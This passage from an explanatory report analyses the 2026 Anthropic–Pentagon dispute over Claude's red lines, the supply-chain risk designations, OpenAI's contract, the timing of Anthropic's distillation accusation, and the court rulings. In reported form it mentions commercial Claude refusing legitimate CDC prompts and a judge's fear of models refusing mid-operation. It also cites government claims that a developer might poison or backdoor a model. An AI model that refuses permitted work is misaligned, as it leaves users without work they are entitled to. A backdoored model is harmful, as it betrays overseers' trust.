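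On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law was inadequate. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". A promise to obey the law doesn't help much if the law permits this. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, also thought the law was failing to keep up, but said this didn't give the department "a blank check" (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*).

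Michael mostly replied that mass surveillance was already illegal and that the department wasn't the FBI, but neither point addresses purchased data. When he discussed it with Pirate Wires, he asked why Anthropic could buy databases and scrape the internet when he couldn't. The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, but a government can use a profile against someone in ways a company can't. Pirate Wires also reported that the department uses commercially obtained data to build better intelligence profiles, so Amodei's example was plausible.

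When CBS News asked Amodei why Anthropic should make such decisions, he said that in a free market "different folks can provide different products under different principles". He thought Congress should probably set the rules eventually, but said that it moves slowly and that Anthropic could see the technology up close. Michael would have agreed that Congress should set the rules, but wanted the laws it had already passed to be the only limits in the meantime.

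Neither side could point to a mission that the red lines had blocked. Anthropic said it knew of none, and Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on 26 February that the department had no interest in either use. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, told the Post that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor and Anthropic worried about misuse. The dispute was over what each side might do later, with much more capable models.

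### Can a supplier be indispensable and a risk?

Hegseth made two opposing threats on 24 February. The supply chain designation would push Claude out of defense work, while the Defense Production Act would compel Anthropic to provide it. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the second threat could mean two quite different orders.

The government might demand the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. It could argue that this changes only the terms of sale, and the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it offers unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the government would be demanding a new product. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the act's broad wording arguably favored the government here.

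An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to make one might violate its freedom of speech. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, which sounds closer to retraining. But as Rozenshtein observed, Hegseth didn't have to win in court, since a believable threat might have been enough to make Anthropic give in.

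Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory". In everyday terms he was wrong, because a customer's dependence on a sole supplier can itself be a risk. That risk had alarmed Michael after the Maduro raid. Before the meeting with Amodei, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the designation unlawful, but accepted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that a vendor able to restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure.

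A customer that depends on one supplier usually looks for another, as Michael was already doing. The designation is meant to guard against a different danger, secret sabotage by an adversary. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions were written into a contract the Pentagon had signed. The only publicly reported use of this kind of power had been against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

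In the legal sense, Amodei's argument is much stronger. Michael later said he worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" or deliberately train it to hallucinate. If the Pentagon seriously feared that, it made little sense to threaten to force the same company's engineers to build a military version. The law also requires the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called the government's record for its actions "slim".

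Reports differed on whether Hegseth was threatening to take one action or both. Axios described the threats as alternatives, as did Sarah Heck in her sworn account, but a senior Pentagon official told Semafor that Hegseth would do both. As alternatives, they could have been two ways to apply pressure, even though their premises conflicted. Carrying out both would have forced Anthropic to supply a model while barring the government from using its products.

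### Amodei's statement of 26 February

Amodei's statement seems written for readers who suspected Anthropic of disloyalty. He begins with his belief in using AI to defend the United States and "defeat our autocratic adversaries", then describes Claude's work in intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He gives the red lines only after that and a paragraph on China.

In the China paragraph, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Department of War had designated as Chinese Military Companies. Anthropic had also shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude, and had argued for strong export controls on chips. He didn't mention the accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic had published three days earlier.

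This record is good evidence against the suggestion that Anthropic resembles a foreign adversary. It does less to address the Pentagon's worry about reliability, because a company that gives up that much revenue on principle might also withdraw its product from the military on principle. The point about export controls was also unlikely to help with the White House, because in January Amodei had compared the administration's policy of allowing AI chip exports to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

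Several later sentences seem to answer Michael's complaints, though Amodei didn't name him. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner", which covers both the Palantir question and the supposed phone call. He said the two uses had "never been included" in Anthropic's contracts, so it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the deal. As part of his offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, he promised to keep Claude available "for as long as required", though only on the terms Anthropic had already proposed. This addressed the danger of a sudden cutoff.

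Michael was still angry, and wrote on X that night that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to personally control the US military. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon could simply "cancel the contract" if it disliked the terms.

### The posts of 27 February and OpenAI's agreement

Trump and Hegseth chose much harsher measures the next day and justified them in political terms. Trump called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" who had tried to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", according to WYSU's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* (2026). He wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it," although a defense official quoted by Axios three days earlier had said the Pentagon needed it now.

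*Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces Hegseth's post in full. In it, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He blamed "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. He didn't allege sabotage or foreign influence. He didn't invoke the Defense Production Act either, but he declared that Anthropic would keep serving the department during the phase-out, until the department could move to "a better and more patriotic service". Amodei told CBS News that evening that the government's statements were "retaliatory and punitive", and that he still wanted a deal within the red lines.

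OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day, which made the government's position harder to explain. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed both of Anthropic's red lines as its own and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. It also opposed the supply chain designation.

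The published contract language is looser than those red lines. It lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the policy stopped requiring human control, this clause would no longer clearly forbid that use. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist now, but in the published wording only the weapons directive has a date that shows which version applies.

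OpenAI relied more on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, so the company argued that they can't power fully autonomous weapons. Running in the cloud makes this harder, but a drone with a good data link might still take instructions from a distant data center. OpenAI also runs its own safety systems, can update them, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. On paper, its guardrails could therefore block a request in the middle of an operation, which is what Michael feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have minded less because it would no longer depend on one company. Michael said he wanted all the labs on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

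On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are open to some interpretation, but the ban covers the practice Amodei had warned about four days before. Michael had told CBS News that existing law made such a written promise unnecessary. Some people at OpenAI were still uneasy, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned on 7 March, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

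## Was the accusation timed to the Pentagon dispute?

The accusation probably wasn't timed to the Pentagon dispute, though nobody outside Anthropic can rule that out. Anthropic published it about three hours after news broke that Hegseth had summoned Amodei, and clearly wanted officials in Washington to read it. But the argument over distillation and chip exports explains the post's content and its appearance in February well, and the exact day may easily have been chance.

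Each possible explanation would leave different evidence. If the timing was a coincidence, Anthropic published when it finished investigating and writing, and the post should read as it would have in a quiet week. If Anthropic was responding to the debate on distillation and chips, it should have emphasized export controls, published near other news on those subjects, and made similar accusations at other times. If it had the Pentagon in mind, the evidence might include a date moved at short notice, some mention of its military work, and later use of the accusation in the dispute. More than one explanation could be true. For example, Anthropic might have written the post because of the chip debate and then moved it by a few days because of Hegseth.

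### The order of publication on 23 February

News of the summons came first. PoweredbyAI's *Defense Secretary summons Anthropic's Amodei over military use of Claude* (2026), which summarizes Axios' *Hegseth to meet Anthropic CEO as Pentagon threatens banishment* (2026), is timestamped 8:24 PM IST. If that is Indian time, the summary came out at 9:54 a.m. in Washington, and Axios had published before then. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) is timestamped 11:38 a.m., but its headline marks it as an update, so an earlier version existed.

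Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) is timestamped exactly 1:00 p.m. Anthropic announced its post about the accusation on X a quarter of an hour later. X encodes the time in every post's ID, and a copy of a Hacker News discussion on frontpage preserves the ID of this one, 2025997928242811253. Dividing it by 2²² gives the milliseconds since X's starting point in November 2010, which works out to 18:15:22 UTC, or 1:15 p.m. Eastern.

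| Washington time | UTC | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9:54 a.m. | Before 14:54 | Axios on the summons |
| 11:38 a.m. | 16:38 | Bloomberg on the meeting (updated version) |
| 1:00 p.m. | 18:00 | Bloomberg on the accusation |
| 1:15 p.m. | 18:15 | Anthropic's announcement on X |
| By 1:04 a.m. on Tuesday | By 06:04 on Tuesday | Reuters on DeepSeek's chips |

Even without the Indian timestamp, Bloomberg's two reports put the news of the meeting at least 82 minutes ahead of the accusation.

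Bloomberg almost certainly had the accusation in advance. Companies often give reporters a story early if they agree to hold it until a set hour, and the timing of exactly 1:00 p.m. suggests such an agreement. Roth (2026) reports in The Verge article *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of using Claude* that the Wall Street Journal also had the story early. Fox News had interviewed Klein and asked three Chinese companies for comment. Anthropic would have struggled to arrange all this in the three hours after Axios' story appeared.

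Anthropic knew about the meeting before Axios' readers did. Its spokesperson gave Axios a comment for the story, and a defense official told the site that "Anthropic knows this is not a get-to-know-you meeting". Nobody has reported when the Pentagon invited Amodei. Anthropic had plenty of time to build a press campaign around the meeting if the invitation came the previous Thursday, but very little if it came on Monday morning.

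Judging by the timestamps, Anthropic knew by 1:00 p.m. that its post would appear alongside news of the meeting, and it went ahead. It could have asked the reporters to wait a week. In a sense, Anthropic chose the timing by keeping the planned date, but people who suspect deliberate timing usually mean more than that.

### Whom did Anthropic want to reach?

36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet, made the most direct charge about the timing. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, 36Kr called the post a lobbying document that was timed to the Pentagon negotiations and invoked a Chinese threat to win a contract dispute. ChinaTalk's summary mentions no Anthropic insider or internal document, so 36Kr seems to have based the charge on the post's date and tone. ChinaTalk also dated Hegseth's demands to the 23rd, a day too early.

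36Kr was right about the lobbying. Anthropic called on policymakers twice in a fairly short post, warned that "the window to act is narrow", and devoted a section to export controls. Klein told Fox News that naming the labs might prompt "thoughtful government action", or at least some engagement with the companies. Anthropic also listed DeepSeek first, despite its tiny share of the exchanges. Lambert attributed this in Interconnects to DeepSeek being the household name for Chinese AI in the United States. One Hacker News commenter wrote within about two hours that Anthropic was writing for "the regulators". The early comments on frontpage are full of complaints about hypocrisy and self-interest, but none mentions the Pentagon.

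Fox News was a sensible choice for this purpose because it has many Republican readers, and Republicans held the White House and the chair of the House China committee. Fox labeled its story "FIRST ON FOX" and said it had obtained the report first, although Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal clearly had the story too. Blockchain.News' *Top AI Firm Alleges 24,000 Fake Accounts Used by Chinese Labs* (2026), which covers the Fox story, is timestamped 6:00 PM with no time zone. If that is UTC, Fox published no later than the minute Bloomberg did. So Fox probably had early access and a long interview, but not much of an exclusive.

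All of this is good evidence of whom Anthropic wanted to reach, but not of why it made the accusation when it did. Any company that wanted tighter chip controls in early 2026 had to persuade Republicans, whatever the Pentagon was doing. OpenAI had taken its own complaint about DeepSeek to the House China committee. Anthropic would have had the same reason to call Fox News on 9 February or 9 March.

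The post's national-security language doesn't do much to explain its timing either. Anthropic warned about bioweapons, cyberattacks and authoritarian governments, as it had for years, and wrote that it had "consistently supported export controls". The post's phrase "mass surveillance" refers to foreign governments, although Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over mass surveillance. Anthropic mentioned neither its military contract nor its work on classified networks, the obvious things to mention if it wanted to impress Hegseth.

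Some news outlets drew the connection themselves. *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions*, in India's Open Magazine, described the post as linking the argument over Claude's safeguards with wider geopolitical concerns. It was natural to report the two stories together because they involved the same company on the same day, but readers could think that Anthropic had connected them.

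### The debate over DeepSeek and American chips

The debate over what Chinese labs were taking from the United States had been running for months. In December, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed claims from unnamed sources that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. The sources said that the chips first went into data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, and that smugglers took the equipment apart after it passed inspection and shipped the chips to China.

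In late January, the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, claimed in a letter to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek a different kind of help, technical support that improved its R1 model (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). OpenAI's memo and Google's report followed on 12 February. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's post as part of a controversy over distillation that had been growing in the American AI industry since the start of the year. Just Security, an American law and policy site, also discusses the February disclosures as a group.

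On the day of Anthropic's post, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported the claim by about 1 a.m. on Tuesday in Washington, some 12 hours after Anthropic's accusation. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, and that the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them from the model. The official also said the model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

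The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, so the report's only source is the anonymous official. Still, this was the first time the government had confirmed the story about the Blackwell chips.

The claim came at an awkward time for the administration. In December, Trump had allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but shipments were stalled over the conditions of the approvals. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling such chips to China made rivals like Huawei less eager to catch up. Opponents feared the chips would end up helping the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the Blackwell news showed why exporting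 any AI chips to China was dangerous. Anthropic's post supported McGuire's side.

This makes the debate a good explanation for the post, but the Reuters story is of limited use on timing because it did not report whether the official spoke before or after 1:00 p.m. The official may have been reacting to Anthropic, which would show how quickly the accusation entered the debate. If the official had planned to speak anyway, the two disclosures about DeepSeek fell on the same Monday by coincidence or by arrangement. In either case, Anthropic could have made the accusation without thinking about Hegseth.

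Reuters reported that DeepSeek was about to release its new model, perhaps as early as the following week, which could also explain why Anthropic published in late February. If Anthropic wanted people to ask how much of that model came from Claude, it made sense to publish before the release. This is a guess, because Anthropic's post didn't mention the coming release.

The investigation also began well before the summons. The campaigns had lasted weeks or months, and Anthropic wrote that it had followed MiniMax's from the collection of data "through to model launch". It therefore can't have finished the post until MiniMax had released the model. Anthropic did not name that model, so outsiders can't tell how long it had the findings before publishing them. A gap of three months would make the choice of date look much odder than a gap of three days, which would suggest that Anthropic published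 as soon as it could.

Anthropic later made a similar accusation, telling senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic probably still wanted support in Washington then, so the comparison is imperfect. But because Anthropic has reported distillation more than once, it is unlikely to have done so only for one meeting.

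The debate explains why Anthropic made its accusation in February better than it explains why it did so on 23 February. Anthropic could have joined OpenAI and Google on 12 February. The eleven-day delay is consistent with Anthropic still finishing its own report or waiting for a good moment.

### How surprising was the date?

The Pentagon dispute made news so often in late February that almost any date would have looked suspicious. Take the period from 15 February, when Axios reported the threat to end the relationship, to the 27th, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The 15th was a Sunday, so the period has ten weekdays. At least six of them brought a major development:

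- On the 19th, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three other labs were negotiating with the Pentagon and debating internally what to accept.
- On the 23rd, the news of the summons came out.
- On the 24th, Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum.
- On the 25th, OpenAI's Sam Altman became involved, according to Metz (2026), in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*.
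- On the 26th, Amodei publicly refused.
- On the 27th, Trump and Hegseth announced their measures.

A random weekday therefore had at least a 60% chance of being one of these days. Excluding Monday the 16th, a federal holiday (Presidents' Day), raises the figure to 67%. A stricter reader might not count the developments on the 19th and the 25th, which mainly concerned Anthropic's rivals, and that would lower the 60% to 40%.

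People also notice when two events almost coincide. If Anthropic had published on Friday the 20th, someone could have pointed out that the summons came on the next working day. If we also count the weekday before each of the six developments, eight of the ten dates would have looked suspicious.

But the choice of period matters a lot, and this one makes coincidence look more likely because it covers the height of the dispute. Of the 36 weekdays from 9 January, when Hegseth issued his AI strategy, to 27 February, seven had a major development, or about 19%, counting the strategy itself. The true share is probably higher because the list leaves out anything that happened between those developments. The period could start even earlier, since Albergotti traced the bad feeling to early December. But if Anthropic was waiting for MiniMax's launch, it probably could not have published on most of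 the earlier dates.

The 23rd was a busy day, and it was also the day before the meeting. A date chosen at random from the ten would have been the 23rd only 10% of the time. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how likely someone deliberately timing the accusation would have been to choose that day.

Suppose someone initially thought there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would time the post to the dispute. If a deliberate plan could have meant posting on any of the six busy days, a post on a busy day was certain under the plan and 60% likely by chance. A busy-day post was therefore about 1.7 times as likely under the plan, which raises the 10% to roughly 16%. If a planner would instead have chosen the eve of the meeting half the time, that date was five times as likely under the plan as by chance (50% against 10%), which raises the 10% to about 36%.

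The starting figure is only an illustration, and someone with a lower opinion of Anthropic would start higher. The larger ratio holds only if Anthropic learned of the meeting early enough to plan around it, which nobody has established. The date is evidence of deliberate timing, but weaker evidence than the phrase "the same day" suggests.

Anthropic also said on 24 February, the day of the meeting, that it was softening its core safety policy to remain competitive, DW reported. One could read this as a concession to Hegseth and see both the policy change and the distillation accusation as parts of a plan. Or one could conclude that a large AI company announces something important most weeks, so any announcement that week would have coincided with the Pentagon dispute.

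### Would the accusation have helped with Hegseth?

The China paragraph in Amodei's statement of 26 February shows that Anthropic thought its record on China was useful in the dispute, which makes 36Kr's theory of the motive believable. But the paragraph didn't mention the accusation, which would have fitted easily. Amodei may have thought that everyone had heard about it, or that bringing it up would look opportunistic. Still, if Anthropic had published the accusation to help its side in the dispute, it is strange that its chief executive didn't use it.

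The accusation would also have been awkward for Anthropic to use in the dispute, because it meant admitting that Chinese labs had got past the company's controls on a large scale. That was unlikely to reassure officials who were threatening to call Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's versions of Claude ran on separate, classified systems, so the breach didn't affect them, but Anthropic would have had to explain that.

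Anthropic's call for stronger chip controls also went against Trump's decision on the H200 and the views of his AI adviser. A senior Pentagon official had just told Axios that "the problem with Dario is, with him, it's ideological". Campaigning publicly for controls that the White House was loosening would probably have confirmed that opinion. Anthropic could have misjudged the effect, so this doesn't rule out deliberate timing. But it makes the Pentagon dispute a less likely reason for the date, especially since the chip debate was a good reason by itself.

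### Which records would settle it?

The messages in which Anthropic offered the story to Fox News, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal and agreed when they could publish would show whether it did so before or after the Pentagon invited Amodei to the meeting. If Anthropic had promised them 23 February before it received the invitation, it did not choose the date because of the meeting. It might still have had the wider dispute in mind, since the Pentagon's threats had been public since the 15th. If it first approached reporters after the invitation, or moved an agreed date to the 23rd, deliberate timing would be much more likely.

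Anthropic's drafts and publication calendar would show when the company finished the investigation, whether anyone changed the publication date, and whether the section on export controls was added late. Fox News reported that Anthropic had shared its findings with government bodies, so some officials may also know when it planned to publish.

Court cases often make such records public, and Anthropic filed two against the government on 9 March, as Hendrix notes. But those cases are about why the government punished Anthropic, so neither side's lawyers have much reason to ask when Anthropic scheduled the blog post. The reporters are a more promising source because each knows when Anthropic first contacted them.

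## How did the Pentagon and the courts treat Anthropic after that week?

Accusing the Chinese labs does not seem to have helped Anthropic with the Pentagon. Nine days after publishing the accusation, the company received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk under two laws that Congress had passed mainly to guard against hostile foreigners. When Pentagon officials brought up China, they used it as an argument against Anthropic. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether Hegseth had acted lawfully, and by early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

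### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic twice on 3 March. One designation relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, the 2010 law on military purchasing. The other relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed its two lawsuits of 9 March in different courts, one there and one in San Francisco.

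| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| What worried Congress | Sabotage through a global technology supply chain | Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, quotes a Senate report that gives the examples behind the 2018 act. Kaspersky is a Russian security software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Huawei and ZTE are Chinese telecommunications companies whose equipment, according to the report, the Chinese government had used "for nefarious purposes". Anthropic, an American company that had just accused three Chinese companies of distillation, knew of no earlier designation under section 4713. If it was right, it was the first company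 designated under a power that Congress created partly because of Huawei.

The 2010 law defines the danger as an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 act also covers anyone who might "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the technology. In its brief, Anthropic applies this wording to "adversaries" and "hostile actors", but neither term appears in the definition it quotes. The 2018 act's broader wording may have made the second designation easier to defend.

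Under the 2018 act, two senior officials must normally recommend the designation, and the company then has 30 days to argue against it before the secretary decides. The secretary can change the order of these steps if an urgent national security interest requires it. Hegseth invoked that exception in a single sentence. He had announced the designation on X four days before the officials recommended it. Anthropic first saw the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The company told the court that there could hardly have been an emergency, since Hegseth had ordered the military to keep using Claude for up to six months.

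Under the 2018 act, Anthropic could no longer supply the Pentagon as a contractor or subcontractor, and other contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. The department cancelled Anthropic's agreement worth up to $200 million and gave its offices and contractors 180 days to remove Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation and the other measures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

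### How China entered the Pentagon's case

The Pentagon gave its original reasons in a four-page memo that Emil Michael approved on 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, taken the dispute to the press and questioned how the military had used Claude. He called the company a "hostile party" whose model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

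Neither China nor distillation comes up in this account of how the risk grew. Michael apparently did not treat Anthropic's accusation as an admission that Chinese labs had got past its controls, which would have counted against the company, or as evidence that it looked for foreign intruders and reported them, which would have counted in its favor.

In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael raised concerns about Anthropic's Chinese employees. Foreign governments sometimes pressure citizens who work abroad, so a defense department has reason to ask about this. But other American AI labs also employ many Chinese researchers, and the Pentagon signed agreements with them. According to the brief, the department's counterintelligence agency had also granted Anthropic Top Secret clearances for its facilities and personnel after an 18-month review. Such reviews normally look at foreign ties.

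The argument about employees doesn't seem to have mattered much afterwards. By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, wrote that this left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. The government based its distrust mainly on the company's statements to the press and criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI.

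Michael made a different argument about China on the *All-In* podcast, saying that adversaries would strip American models of their guardrails and use them against the United States. This resembles Anthropic's warning that distilled copies of Claude would lose its safeguards, but it would also apply if spies stole a model's weights, so Michael may not have had distillation in mind. Either way, the remark shows how the accusation could work against Anthropic, because if China's army can get a copy of Claude without restrictions, the Pentagon can ask why American troops should have to accept them.

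That argument has some force against the restrictions Anthropic had already given up, but less against the two red lines. Claude wouldn't become any more reliable because an enemy was willing to let an unreliable model choose targets, and nothing China does with AI gives the Pentagon a reason to carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic replied to the charge of hostility mainly by arguing in the brief that someone who wanted to subvert the military's systems would have "quietly accepted" the Pentagon's terms and done the damage in secret, instead of arguing in public. The brief also describes Anthropic's record on national security, including the special models it built for the government. Like Amodei's statement of 26 February, this part of the brief does not mention the accusation against the Chinese labs.

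ChinaTalk, a China-focused newsletter that had relayed 36Kr's claim about the timing of Anthropic's distillation accusation, joined a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and the designation under the 2010 law. She did not make the Pentagon use Claude or stop it from moving to another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend her decision.

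Lin went further in her final ruling on 27 August, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic's conduct didn't meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, because the law covers covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly over a contract.

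An email from Michael was awkward for the government's case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, his memo had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The government's lawyers could not reconcile the two by arguing that a good contract would have removed the threat, because they told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract's terms.

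The government also changed its account of the danger. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model doesn't change by itself, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this.

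In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. That risk is harder to rule out, since testing may not reveal everything a model has learned to do. But as Lin pointed out, many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude.

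Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure, as the law requires. The government's lawyers also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

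Lin supported part of her ruling with the case of Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for vehicles. The Pentagon had put Hesai on its list of "Chinese military companies". On 18 August the D.C. Circuit found that the government should have let Hesai respond before making that decision final. Lin saw no good reason to give Anthropic less of a chance to respond.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no part in the ban or had taken only temporary steps.

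In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. He is right that such a supplier is hard to plan around, but Lin had left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic, which would have ended the uncertainty without calling the company a potential saboteur.

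### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the second designation while they considered Anthropic's Washington case. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), quotes their description of Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision.

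The judges thought that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some harm that no later ruling could undo, but they found that the balance of harms favored the government. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained" risk of financial loss to one private company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The comparison would be more convincing if the military hadn't been relying on Claude in that same conflict, under Hegseth's own phase-out plan.

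At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. They focused on how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply equally to the models OpenAI and Google were selling to the Pentagon. But the judges also suggested that the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could help justify the decision. Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, was much more critical of Hegseth.

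The court asked for more written arguments two days later, and again in June, after Anthropic received the Pentagon's answer to its request for reconsideration. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. The two judges held that it was reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and they rejected the claim of retaliation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story in Defense News. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the phrase "ample support" to describe the court's view of the Pentagon's decision.

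Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. This seems to be a different danger from the one Lin examined, which was whether Anthropic could or would interfere with Claude. She found no evidence for that. A model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, without anyone at the company intervening at the time. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

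A refusal during a battle would be much more serious. But the Pentagon used a special version with fewer restrictions and could test it on realistic requests beforehand. Calling such a refusal sabotage is also a stretch, even if "otherwise manipulate" is broad enough to include limits that a company deliberately trains into its model. The majority was more willing than Lin to leave that judgment to the defense secretary.

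Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a strange reason to dissent, so the entry is probably missing a "not".

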